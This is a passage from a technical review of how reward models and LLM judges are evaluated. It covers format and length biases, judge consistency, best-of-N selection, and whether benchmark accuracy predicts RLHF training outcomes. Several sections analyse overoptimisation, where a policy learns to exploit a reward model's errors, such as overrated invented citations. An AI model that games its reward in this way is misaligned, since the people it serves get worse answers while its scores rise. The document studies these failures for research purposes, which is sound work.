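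In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, every chosen solution gives its final result in a LaTeX box and every rejected solution gives it under the heading "# Answer", so format alone identifies the chosen solution. When Wu and colleagues swapped the two formats, accuracy fell from over 95% to as low as 73%. A reward model could therefore have gained many points on these pairs by learning to prefer boxes. Accuracy of 73% is still better than chance, so the model must have learned something else as well.

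Wu and colleagues also trained two reward models, one in the standard way and one with an extra penalty for giving a text and its paraphrase different scores.

| RewardBench section | Standard, original items | Standard, edited items | With penalty, original items | With penalty, edited items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 78.3% | 90.5% | 82.6% |
| Chat Hard | 70.6% | 54.1% | 66.4% | 57.7% |
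| Safety | 84.6% | 75.3% | 78.9% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 65.9% | 84.9% | 69.1% |

The standard model scores higher in every section on the original items, but the other model scores higher in three of the four on the edited items. The exception is Safety, where the other model's score drops less only because it started lower. The averages mix likely edits with very unlikely ones, including a prompt written in a letter-substitution cipher. Paraphrasing is more representative of ordinary use, and it lowered the standard model's scores by 5 to 12 points.

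*Toward robust LLM-based judges* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tests for bias with JudgeBiasBench, a benchmark covering 12 features that should not affect a verdict, including length, attractive formatting, a confident tone and the author's stated race. For length and other stylistic features, a language model rewrote both answers so that the rejected one had the feature and the chosen one did not. A stronger model then checked that the chosen answer was still better. The main measure is the share of a judge's correct verdicts that become wrong after the edit.

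Two scalar reward models had almost the same accuracy on the unedited pairs. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B scored 83.0%, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct-RM-RB2, a model from the RewardBench 2 project, scored 83.1%. After the edits, the Skywork model lost 11.4% of its correct verdicts and the RewardBench 2 model lost 23.3%. On the length test alone, they lost 15.5% and 38.2%, respectively.

A verdict can change from right to wrong without bias, since any rewriting can change a close decision in either direction. Across the nine features that apply to scalar models, 288 of the Skywork model's verdicts changed from right to wrong and 243 changed from wrong to right, so its accuracy fell by only 1.5 points. For the other model, the counts were 588 and 161, and accuracy fell by 14.2 points. This second model clearly favoured the added features. The evidence of bias in the Skywork model is weaker overall,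 although a fifth of its correct verdicts became wrong when the rejected answer had more attractive formatting.

Zhou and colleagues also trained reward models to resist these biases by adding rejected answers that showed the unwanted features. With Qwen2.5-7B as the base, this cut the share of lost verdicts from 33.3% to 12.2%. Accuracy on RewardBench rose only from 89.9% to 90.6%, so that benchmark alone would not have revealed the difference.

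But the training and the test used the same list of biases. The new model was also more accurate on the edited pairs (80.5%) than on the original ones (75.5%). If it had ignored the added features, the two scores should have been about the same. It had probably learned to penalize those features, which would raise its accuracy on this test but lower it wherever the longer or better-formatted answer is better.

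Bias in a fine-tuned judge may also come from its base model. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six general models, none fine-tuned as a judge, on pairs of answers with invented dates, 1950 for one and 2025 for the other. Swapping the dates changed the share of verdicts for the first answer by 30 percentage points for GPT-4o on factual explanations and by 71 points for Claude 3 Haiku on creative writing. Neither model mentioned the dates when explaining these verdicts. A similar result for a fine-tuned judge would therefore not show that the fine-tuning was responsible.

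### Judges that became more consistent

In studies that also tested the base model, fine-tuning has often made the judge steadier. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured consistency without reference labels. For each of 650 questions, judges compared every pair of six answers in both orders. The table shows the share of pairs on which the two verdicts disagreed in the harder version of the test, where one model wrote all six answers.

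| Base model | Inconsistent before | Fine-tuned judge | Inconsistent after | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | M-Prometheus-3B | 49.0% | −29% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 68.7% | JudgeLRM-3B | 75.7% | +10% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | M-Prometheus-7B | 52.8% | −35% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 81.5% | JudgeLRM-7B | 64.3% | −21% |
| Mistral-7B | 76.5% | Prometheus-7B-V2.0 | 59.2% | −23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 57.3% | Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B | 44.0% | −23% |

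Five of the six judges became much more consistent, but JudgeLRM-3B became less consistent. Feng and colleagues suggest that the smaller JudgeLRM model overfitted to flaws in its training data, while the larger one could overcome them by reasoning. This is a guess, because they did not vary the data. The most consistent of the six still gave contradictory judgments on 44% of pairs, compared with 25% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

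A judge can pass this test perfectly without being accurate, for example by always preferring the longer answer. Across thirteen general models, the more consistent ones tended to make fewer errors on RewardBench 2 questions, with a rank correlation of 0.89. This makes the five improvements encouraging, but a correlation between different models doesn't guarantee that fine-tuning one model for consistency will reduce its errors. Some of the benefit may also be possible without training. When Feng and colleagues had a judge write one set of criteria per question and reuse it for every pair, inconsistency fell by 16%.

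### What a second benchmark adds

A second benchmark is most useful when its results could contradict those of the first. Zhou and colleagues report results for two fine-tuned judges and their base models on four general benchmarks. One is Selene-1-Mini, a published judge that, going by its full name, is based on Llama 3.1 8B. The other is a version of Qwen2.5-7B that the researchers trained without their bias examples. Verdicts again had to be right in both answer orders.

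| Model | RewardBench | RM-Bench | RMB | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.2% | 50.8% | 57.0% | 30.3% |
| Selene-1-Mini | 80.2% | 58.0% | 60.6% | 24.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3% | 45.8% | 59.3% | 37.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 80.4% | 61.8% | 61.6% | 53.4% |

On RewardBench the two fine-tuned judges are level, and Selene has gained more over its base model, at 18 points. On JudgeBench, whose paired answers are similar in style, Selene scores 5.4 points below its base model, while the Qwen judge scores 16.3 points above its own. With 350 pairs, Selene's drop could be chance, as Selene and its base model both score close to the 25% that guessing would produce. Even so, Selene's gain on RewardBench did not carry over to finding errors in answers that are similar in style.

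RM-Bench alone would have been a weaker check because it reuses RewardBench's prompts, although its style variations do test something new. JudgeBench's knowledge questions would also be a poor second test for the judges that Singh and colleagues trained on MMLU-Pro, because the questions come from that dataset and the pairs are built the same way as the training pairs.

Adding a second benchmark built the same way as the first mainly reduces the error due to chance. Suppose a judge has learned to prefer boxed answers, and this adds ten points to its accuracy on each of two 350-pair tests. Combining the tests lowers the standard error by about 30%, as doubling the size of one test would, but the ten points remain. Using the same questions without boxed answers would remove them. Running the base model on that version too would show whether the unboxed answers were simply harder to judge.

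## Does a higher score mean better choices among several answers?

A judge whose accuracy gain holds on new questions and edited inputs may still be no better at best-of-N selection. The user sees only the top-rated answer, so the order of the others doesn't matter. A pairwise benchmark, however, counts every pair equally.

Sixteen candidate answers make 120 possible pairs, and only 15 of these include the best answer. A judge that orders the other 15 answers perfectly but ranks the best one last gets 105 of the 120 pairs right (87.5%), yet never selects the best answer. A second judge that always ranks the best answer first but orders the rest at random gets only about 56% of the pairs right on average. The first judge selects the second-best answer, which may be almost as good as the best, but accuracy doesn't measure how much quality is lost.

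A benchmark can also contain many pairs in which one answer is much worse than the other. Suppose half the pairs in a test include an obviously bad answer, and fine-tuning raises accuracy on only these pairs, from 90% to 100%. Overall accuracy rises by five points. But if one capable model writes all the candidates, few of them will be obviously bad, so the judge will mostly choose as it did before.

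### RewardBench 2's selection experiment

Malik and colleagues tested whether a reward model's score on RewardBench 2 predicts how well it chooses among several answers. They had an early version of Tülu 3 8B write 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests. Two of the tests cover mathematics, and the others cover reasoning, programming, factual questions, instruction following and open-ended chat. Each of 113 reward models then chose one answer per prompt, and the researchers graded the choices. The correlation between the models' average RewardBench 2 scores and the grades of their chosen answers was 0.87.

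Scores in the Factuality domain correlated most strongly with selection results. Math scores predicted selection results well on the mathematics and programming tests. Focus and Ties scores had weaker correlations, perhaps because none of the seven tests directly measures the skills those domains cover.

A correlation of 0.87 means the benchmark separates strong reward models from weak ones well. It is much weaker evidence about a gain of two points, because the 113 models varied widely in strength. Malik and colleagues give both scores for 17 of their own models, whose benchmark scores run from 6% to 73%. The correlation across all 17 is 0.91, but it falls to 0.65 without the three weakest.

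Among the remaining 14 models, a model that scores two points higher on the benchmark selects answers that score about 0.5 points higher on average. The models typically deviate from this trend by 1.9 points. If the deviations are independent and normally distributed, then when two models are two points apart on the benchmark, the higher-scoring one is the better selector in only about 57% of pairs.

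A reward model and a further fine-tuned version of it have much in common, so comparing them may be less noisy. But changing only the training data can move the two scores in opposite directions. The four reward models below have the same base model, learning rate and number of passes through the data.

| Training data | RewardBench 2 | Average score of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu, first run | 60.0% | 53.6 |
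| Tülu, second run | 59.1% | 53.0 |
| Skywork | 65.6% | 49.2 |
| Both | 67.9% | 53.8 |

Replacing the Tülu data with Skywork's raised the benchmark score by about six points and lowered the selection score by about four. One likely reason is that Skywork's data raised the Focus score, which has little connection with these selection results, and lowered the Factuality score, which is most closely connected with them. Training on both datasets raised the benchmark score by about eight points but improved selection by less than one.

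The 0.87 also depends on which model generated the answers. Malik and colleagues tried stronger generators, but too many of the 16 answers were then correct, which left the reward models little to distinguish. They chose a weaker generator to get a clearer signal. Their result therefore applies to answers of very uneven quality, and someone selecting among a current model's answers may need a judge that can make finer distinctions.

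### Agreement overall and within a prompt

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) studied choosing among more similar answers. The main test used 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each, all written by large Llama models. GPT-5 rated every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared the ratings with reference scores supplied with the data. GPT-5 was not fine-tuned as a judge, so the study tests ways of measuring judges, not the effect of training.

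The overall correlation between GPT-5's ratings and the reference scores was 0.47, which many teams would consider acceptable. To see what this was worth in practice, Landesberg calculated recovery, the share of the possible improvement over random choice that the judge achieves:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{Q_{\text{judge}} - Q_{\text{random}}}{Q_{\text{best}} - Q_{\text{random}}}$$

Here *Q* is the average reference score of the answers chosen by the judge, at random, or with perfect knowledge. GPT-5's recovery was 21.0% (95% interval 18.9% to 23.3%). It picked the best of the four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

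An invented example with two prompts shows how overall correlation can mislead:

| Prompt | Answer | Reference score | Judge 1 | Judge 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | A | 90 | 85 | 60 |
| Easy | B | 80 | 85 | 50 |
| Easy | C | 70 | 85 | 40 |
| Hard | D | 50 | 45 | 60 |
| Hard | E | 40 | 50 | 50 |
| Hard | F | 30 | 45 | 40 |

Judge 1 has an overall correlation of 0.92 with the reference scores because it gives the easy prompt's answers higher ratings. But it rates A, B and C equally and rates E above D. Its choices have an average quality of 60, the same as random choice, so its recovery is 0%. Judge 2 has an overall correlation of 0.38 because it gives both prompts the same ratings. But it always selects the best answer, so its recovery is 100%.

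The within-prompt correlation removes differences between prompts. To calculate it, a researcher subtracts each prompt's average from its scores and correlates what remains. In the example, it is 0 for Judge 1 and 1 for Judge 2. In Landesberg's test, it was 0.27 for GPT-5. Differences between prompts accounted for 81% of the variance in the reference scores and 74% in GPT-5's scores. Much of the overall agreement therefore came from which prompts had better answers.

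Adjusting the ratings can raise the overall correlation without improving selection. Landesberg rescaled five judges' ratings to match the reference scores more closely, without reversing the order of any two answers. Overall correlation rose by about 23% on average, while recovery fell by 0.3 points.

Overall correlation is still useful for comparing very different judges. On a shared sample of 500 prompts, it ranked the five judges in the same order as recovery did, from GPT-5.2 at the top (correlation 0.87, recovery 69.4%) to Llama 3.3 70B at the bottom (correlation 0.31, recovery 18.6%).

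### What this means for judgment accuracy

Differences between prompts can inflate accuracy when a judge grades single answers, but they have little effect on pairwise accuracy, because each pairwise verdict compares two answers to the same prompt. Suppose a test has equal numbers of easy and hard questions, and 90% of the answers to the easy ones are correct but only 10% of the answers to the hard ones. A judge that approves every answer to an easy question and rejects every answer to a hard one scores 90%, but it can't choose between two answers to the same question because it gives both the same verdict.

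Easy pairs can still inflate pairwise accuracy. Landesberg's data includes a fifth, deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, which the main test leaves out. Including it raised GPT-5's agreement with the reference on untied pairs from 67.6% to 88.2%, the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, and recovery from 21.0% to 67.2%. GPT-5 was no better at choosing among the four similar answers. Recovery rose because avoiding the bad answer accounted for much of the possible improvement.

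Recovery also varied between existing benchmarks. In another of Landesberg's tests, rating answers one at a time gave a recovery of 86.7% on 300 RewardBench 2 prompts but 31.8% on 512 PPE mathematics prompts, with four candidates per prompt in both. PPE's wrong answers are models' own mistakes, whereas RewardBench 2 includes planted errors and off-topic answers. The benchmarks also cover different subjects, so the source of the wrong answers may explain only part of the gap.

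### Ties and pairwise judging

GPT-5 used only about 20 different ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. It gave both answers the same rating in 67% of pairs, while the reference scores tied in 16%. When two answers tie for the highest rating, the choice between them is random.

Landesberg tested whether GPT-5 could detect differences between answers that its ratings did not reflect. On 7,000 pairs, GPT-5 either rated each answer separately or compared the two and picked the better one, with ties allowed.

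| Method | Ties | Agreement, with ties worth half | Recovery with two candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ratings | 59.8% | 60.5% | 21.1% |
| Direct comparison | 3.9% | 80.6% | 61.2% |

In 3,662 pairs, GPT-5 rated both answers equally when scoring them separately, although their reference scores differed. When it compared the answers directly, it chose the better one in 78.5% of these pairs. The 7,000 pairs included 500 with a deliberately bad answer, which raised recovery for both methods.

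Comparing answers lost its advantage over rating them separately in a stricter test with four candidates, where the judge compared all six pairs. For GPT-4.1-mini, recovery was 12.3% with comparisons and 26.2% with separate ratings. For GPT-5, it was 68.6% with comparisons and 79.8% with separate ratings. The comparisons also used at least twice as many tokens. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts, so they don't show that comparison is generally worse, only that a gain with two candidates may not hold with four.

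Breaking ties helps only if the judge can recognise the better answer. On another 500 prompts, averaging five ratings per answer cut the share of prompts with a tie for first place from 99% to 29%, but selection accuracy rose only from 48.4% to 51.4%.

### Selecting for one particular user

Two studies found weaker links between accuracy and results when the reward model had to predict what a particular user wanted. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) introduced 2,830 pairs of answers in which both are generally good but only one meets the user's criteria. Gemini 3 Flash wrote both answers, following the criteria in the chosen one and avoiding them in the rejected one.

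In the selection test, six scalar reward models chose among 16 answers from Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a very small model. A larger Qwen model then graded each chosen answer against the user's criteria on a scale from 0 to 1. The accuracies below are averages over the benchmark's three domains.

| Reward model | Accuracy | Average grade of selected answers |
|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 7B | 70.9% | 0.2261 |
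| Skywork V2 8B | 68.5% | 0.1871 |
| Skywork V2 1B | 66.9% | 0.1904 |
| Skywork V2 3B | 66.8% | 0.1895 |
| InternLM2 20B | 65.9% | 0.1793 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 54.4% | 0.2193 |

All six reward models improved on the small model's average of 0.136 without selection. But the least accurate reward model came second in selection, only slightly behind the most accurate. The rank correlation between accuracy and selection performance was 0.26, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relationship. One possible reason for the weak correlation is that the benchmark's answers came from Gemini, while the candidates for selection came from a very small model.

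Ma and colleagues call their benchmark a faithful predictor of results, partly because two older personalised test sets had rank correlations of only 0.09. Six models are too few to support this claim. A rough 95% interval for the 0.26 correlation runs from −0.7 to 0.9, and leaving out InternLM2 1.8B raises the correlation to 0.70. They measured each model's accuracy on about 1,000 pairs per domain, but more pairs can't make up for having so few models to rank. Six models are also too few to show that accuracy is useless.

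*The Reward Model Selection Crisis in Personalized Alignment* (2025) reports that reward models 20 points apart in accuracy led to nearly identical output. The study introduced Pref-LaMP, a benchmark that lets researchers compare a model's output with what each user actually wrote. The result is only indirect evidence about best-of-N selection, because the reward model guided the text during generation instead of choosing among finished answers. Guiding generation requires useful scores for unfinished text, which ordinary accuracy tests don't measure.

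The study also measured how often the guided language model favoured the answer a user preferred. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between this rate and the reward model's accuracy was between 0.08 and 0.31. This means that the more accurate of two reward models gave the better guided model about 54% to 66% of the time, ignoring ties.

### Testing selection directly

The number of candidates can also matter. In *Test-Time Personalization* (2026), one version of a personalised reward model selected worse answers as the number of candidates grew. This version used only the model's internal state at the end of the text. Random choice would have given the same average quality with any number of candidates, so for many prompts this reward model must have given worse answers higher scores. A larger set of candidates was more likely to include an answer that it scored too highly.

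A developer can test how well a fine-tuned judge selects answers without training a policy. The base model and the fine-tuned judge choose from the same sets of answers, written by the model that will be used in practice, and people or a checking program grade the choices. Any gain must come from prompts where the two choose different answers. If they differ on 100 of 1,000 prompts and the fine-tuned judge's choices average five points better on those, the average gain across all 1,000 prompts is half a point.

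## Does a more accurate reward model train a better model?

A reward model's errors have more influence in training than in best-of-N selection, because training changes which answers the policy writes. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy learns to write more of that kind. An error that affects almost no pairs in a fixed test can therefore come to affect most of the policy's answers.

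RLHF usually limits this drift with a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Training then tries to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{start}})$$

Here *π* is the policy and *r* is the reward model's score. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy's answer probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and *λ* sets the strength of the penalty. The policy that maximises this expression multiplies each answer's original probability by *e* to the power *r*/*λ*, then rescales the results to sum to 1.

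Suppose one answer in 1,000 contains an invented citation, and the reward model scores these answers 3 points higher than the rest, which all get the same score.

| Situation | Share affected |
|---|---|
| Pairs in a fixed test that include such an answer | 0.2% |
| Answers selected from 16 candidates | 1.6% |
| Answers from the best policy with *λ* = 0.5 | 29% |
| Answers from the best policy with *λ* = 0.3 | 96% |

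Real training usually stops before it reaches the best possible policy, so the last two figures are limits. But they show how an error that lowers accuracy by at most 0.2 points can largely determine the result of training. Overoptimisation happens when training against an imperfect reward model makes the answers worse by the standard the reward model was meant to represent, even though its ratings keep rising.

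### A controlled test with reversed labels

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) measured how well a reward model's accuracy predicts the outcome of training. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, randomly reversing a different share of the training labels for each one. Nobody has a formula for people's true preferences, so they treated each reward model in turn as the true standard and the other nine as imperfect copies of it, which gave 90 pairs.

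They then optimised the same Llama model against each reward model, once with best-of-N selection and once with PPO, without the penalty for moving away from the starting model. The outcome measure was the share of the possible gain that a copy delivered:

$$\text{share of gain} = \frac{Q_{\text{copy}} - Q_{\text{start}}}{Q_{\text{standard}} - Q_{\text{start}}}$$

*Q* is the average quality of the answers, as rated by the standard. Suppose *Q* is 1.0 for the starting model, 3.0 after training against the standard, and 2.2 after training against a copy. Training against the copy then produces 60% of the gain from training against the standard.

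More accurate copies tended to give better results. The rank correlation between accuracy and outcome was 0.75 for selection and 0.61 for PPO. Going by Kendall's tau, which the study also reports, the more accurate of two copies gave the better result about 83% of the time with selection and 73% with PPO, ignoring ties. Wen and colleagues call the link weak, mainly because copies with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality.

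The experiment probably overstates how useful accuracy is in practice. The ten reward models shared a base model and differed only in how many labels were reversed, and the same standard was used to score both the accuracy test and the policies. The 90 combinations also come from only ten PPO policies, so they provide much less evidence than 90 separate training runs would.

### Which test items predict training results

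Accuracy predicted PPO results best on test pairs whose chosen answers came from near the top of the quality ranking and whose rejected answers came from the middle. For selection, pairs of middling and poor answers were more useful. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO pushes the policy further than selection does, so the reward model has to distinguish good answers from very good ones. A benchmark full of obviously bad rejected answers doesn't test that ability.

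A reward model's accuracy on mathematics prompts had a rank correlation of 0.61 with selection results on mathematics, but only 0.15 with PPO results on mathematics. This may be because PPO trains one policy on all the prompts together, so a reward model's errors on one subject can affect the policy's answers on another.

Test results tracked the PPO results slightly better when the test had more answers per prompt. Accuracy had a rank correlation of 0.64 with the PPO results with two answers per prompt and 0.67 with five. The best measure of agreement over the five answers reached 0.69. For the same total number of answers, adding answers to each prompt was generally better than adding prompts, though the advantage shrank as the test grew.

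However, ranking five answers takes more work than comparing two, so Wen and colleagues repeated the experiment with a fixed number of pairwise judgments by simulated annotators who sometimes made mistakes. Using more answers per prompt still helped predict selection results, though the benefit of each additional answer shrank quickly. It did not significantly help predict PPO results.

### Why equal accuracy can lead to different outcomes

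The simplest explanation of overoptimisation is random noise. Suppose the reward model's score is the true quality plus an independent random error, and both follow normal distributions. When an optimiser picks out high scores, it picks out answers that are good and answers whose errors happen to be large and positive. On average, the part of any rise in score that reflects true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2}{\sigma_{\text{quality}}^2 + \sigma_{\text{error}}^2} = \sin^2\!\big(180^\circ \times (a - \tfrac{1}{2})\big)$$

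where *a* is pairwise accuracy. At 60% accuracy, only about 10% of a rise in score is real. At 75% half of it is real, and at 90% about 90% is.

Under these assumptions, quality rises more slowly than the score but never falls. Wen and colleagues found that some of their reward models behaved this way under best-of-N selection. When they used one reward model as the standard, quality hardly dropped however hard they optimised, but when they used another, it fell clearly for nearly all the copies, although their accuracy was similar. The errors in the second case must have been concentrated in the kinds of answers that optimisation favours, rather than being independent noise. Accuracy doesn't reflect this difference because it measures only how many errors there are.

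### Human ratings of trained models

Frick and colleagues tested nine popular reward models by having real users judge the models trained with them. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first wrote 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model scored the answers, and the researchers paired its highest-scoring answer to each prompt with another of the 16. They then used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs. Users of Chatbot Arena compared the resulting models without knowing which was which, and cast 12,190 votes over six days.

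The best of the nine trained models had a rating of 1216 and the worst 1172, with 95% intervals of about 10 points either side. On the usual scale for such ratings, the best would beat the worst in about 56% of votes. The untrained Llama model had a rating of 1178, so four of the nine reward models produced no measurable improvement.

Accuracy on human votes was the best predictor that Frick and colleagues tested, with a reported correlation of 0.77 with the ratings. Measures of how well a reward model ranked whole chatbots had almost no predictive value, and RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the ratings. Using a reward model's weaker categories instead of its average raised the correlation slightly, to 0.80. Frick and colleagues suggest that training can exploit a weakness in any single domain.

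With nine models, a correlation of 0.77 has a 95% interval of roughly 0.2 to 0.95. Choosing the best of many measures after seeing the results also makes the correlation look stronger than it is. A single model can also change such figures substantially. For average accuracy on the checkable pairs, a weaker predictor, the correlation with the ratings falls from about 0.6 to about 0.3 without the top reward model, Athene-RM-70B.

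Two features of the experiment favour accuracy on human votes. First, the test votes, most of the training prompts and the final ratings all came from Chatbot Arena, so a reward model that had learned the preferences of Arena users would do well throughout. Second, with DPO, the reward models scored only answers written by the starting model, not the new kinds of answers that appear as a policy changes, which is where overoptimisation occurs. Frick and colleagues acknowledge that PPO might require different qualities in a reward model.

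### How score gaps affect the speed of learning

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, while policy training also uses the gaps between them. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, studied the effect of these gaps through reward variance, the variance of the scores that a reward model gives to one policy's answers to the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{Var}(r) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

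Here *y* and *y′* are two answers drawn independently from the policy. If the policy's likely answers all get nearly the same score, the variance is close to zero.

Razin and colleagues prove that low variance slows training no matter how accurate the ranking is. Their lower bound on the time needed to raise the policy's average quality by a fixed amount is inversely proportional to the cube root of the average variance. With everything else equal, cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this bound.

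A policy with four possible answers shows why. Give each answer an adjustable weight, with a higher weight making the answer more likely. The policy-gradient method changes the weight of answer *i* in proportion to

$$\pi_i\,(r_i - \bar r)$$

where *π_i* is the answer's current probability and *r̄* is the policy's average score. An answer therefore gains only if it scores above the average, and a small lead gives a small gain.

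Suppose each of four answers starts with a 25% probability. One reward model ranks all four correctly but by tiny margins. The other reverses the top two, so it ranks five of the six pairs correctly, but its margins are wide. The table shows the probabilities after one training step of the same size with each reward model.

| Answer | True quality | Narrow score | Probability after one step | Wide score | Probability after one step |
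|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.52 | 25.5% | 0.7 | 29.1% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.51 | 25.2% | 0.9 | 35.5% |
| C | 0.4 | 0.49 | 24.7% | 0.3 | 19.5% |
| D | 0.1 | 0.48 | 24.5% | 0.1 | 16.0% |

Average quality starts at 0.5 and rises by 0.0045 with the perfect ranking and by 0.068 with the flawed one, about 15 times as much. The flawed ranking's scores have 400 times the variance of the perfect ranking's.

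With unlimited training and no penalty, the flawed ranking's policy would settle on answer B, with a quality of 0.6, while the perfect ranking's policy would slowly reach answer A, with 0.9. But a penalty can prevent the perfect ranking's policy from ever catching up. With *λ* at 0.05, the perfect ranking's narrow margins are too small to outweigh the penalty for moving far from the starting model, and its policy stops at an average quality of 0.59. The policy trained on the flawed ranking's wide scores stops at 0.61.

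Unlike training, best-of-N selection depends only on the order in which the reward model ranks the answers. Selecting from these four answers would always yield A under the perfect ranking and B under the flawed one. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N selection.

### What rescaling changes

Multiplying the narrow scores by 20 would give them the same variance as the wide ones. One step would then raise average quality to 0.588, compared with 0.568 for the flawed ranking. Razin and colleagues therefore put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. On that scale, low variance means that a reward model separates this policy's answers poorly, not just that it uses small numbers.

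GRPO rescales more thoroughly. It samples a group of answers to one prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each and, in its usual form, divides by the group's standard deviation. In the example, the narrow scores for A to D become 1.26, 0.63, −0.63 and −1.26, and the wide scores become 0.63, 1.26, −0.63 and −1.26. The two sets now have equal margins, so the reward model with the perfect ranking trains the better policy from the first step.

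The proof about training time concerns the objective without this rescaling, so it doesn't directly cover GRPO. Razin and colleagues write that the implications of their theory also apply to GRPO, which they used in some additional experiments. The four-answer example shows that the slowdown from small margins can disappear when the scores are exact and the group contains all the answers.

Rescaling can't help if every answer in a group gets the same score, because there is no difference to enlarge. It also enlarges irrelevant differences. If an extra comma changes the narrow reward model's score by 0.02, then after rescaling the comma counts as much as answer A's lead over the average. Rescaling over a whole batch of prompts helps even less, because prompts whose answers have nearly equal scores still contribute little.

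### Experiments with reward variance

Razin and colleagues tested their theory by training a small language model, Pythia-2.8B, with RLOO, another policy-gradient method. The reward model ArmoRM served as the standard of true quality and labelled all the training pairs. They trained five new reward models, each with a different share of prompts whose answers came from the policy itself. The other answers came from UltraFeedback, a public preference dataset. A sixth reward model kept ArmoRM's ranking but compressed the differences between scores.

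| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on UltraFeedback answers | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% policy answers | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% policy answers | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% policy answers | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| 0% policy answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
| ArmoRM's ranking, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |

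The first reward model would rank last of the five on a fixed benchmark built from UltraFeedback, but it was the most accurate of them on the answers it would have to rate in training.

After one pass through the training prompts, the rise in true quality correlated positively with reward variance (0.83) and negatively with accuracy, both on the policy's answers (−0.28) and on UltraFeedback (−0.51). An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, 0.94. The perfectly accurate reward model with compressed scores raised quality much more slowly than less accurate ones. In the first couple of passes, training on one of the imperfect reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM itself. With longer training on an imperfect reward model, quality levelled off sooner and could fall.

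These correlations were calculated from six reward models, one of which the researchers built to combine perfect accuracy with low variance. That model is a large part of why the correlations with accuracy are negative. The experiment shows that accuracy can fail as a predictor, but it can't show how often this happens with ordinary reward models.

Razin and colleagues also trained several starting policies with four public reward models, whose RewardBench scores ranged from 65.4% to 90.9%. The reward model that produced the best answers varied with the policy. The lowest-scoring one, RM-Gemma-2B, had the highest variance in its ratings for every policy, and its ratings rose the most during training. But those ratings were inaccurate, so true quality did not rise to match.

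### RewardBench 2's 17 training runs

Malik and colleagues trained policies with PPO against 17 of their own reward models. Every run started from an early version of Tülu 3 8B, which averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. A version trained with DPO on the preference data used for many of the team's reward models averaged 60.3.

| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Average after selection | Average after PPO |
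|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tülu base, Tülu data alone or with Skywork's | 9 | 49.8–68.7% | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Tülu base, Tülu data with reversed labels | 3 | 6.1–42.0% | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Tülu base, Skywork data only | 2 | 65.6–66.7% | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct base | 3 | 69.4–72.9% | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

For the nine reward models in the first row, a 19-point gap in benchmark score made almost no difference to the trained policy. The best policy overall, which scored 60.7, came from a reward model that scored only 55.6% on the benchmark. The benchmark did identify the very poor reward models, one of which lowered the policy's average from 54.1 to 38.0.

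The three reward models built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had the highest benchmark scores and were the best at selection, but two of them improved the policy by less than two points. The one with the highest benchmark score, 72.9%, improved it by 0.4 points. Lowering the penalty for moving away from the starting model did not close the gap.

Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model should come from the same lineage as the policy. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Tülu 3 8B count as different lineages here, even though they share a pretrained model. The training prompts also mattered. Reward models with a Tülu base did worse when trained only on Skywork's data, whose prompts differed from those used in PPO.

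It is less clear why lineage should matter so much. The Llama-based reward models may have ranked the policy's answers correctly but by margins too small for effective PPO training, in line with Razin and colleagues' argument. They may also have judged the starting policy's answers well but overrated the new kinds of answers that appeared during training. Both explanations are consistent with reward models that select answers well but train the policy poorly, and these runs don't distinguish between them.

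The results in the first row are nearly equal partly because Malik and colleagues tried several training settings and reported the best checkpoint for each reward model. This is reasonable for a developer who can also test checkpoints, but it hides differences in how easily training goes wrong. A reward model that produces a policy that is good only briefly before collapsing can get the same score as one whose policy stays good.

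### Right verdicts for the wrong reasons

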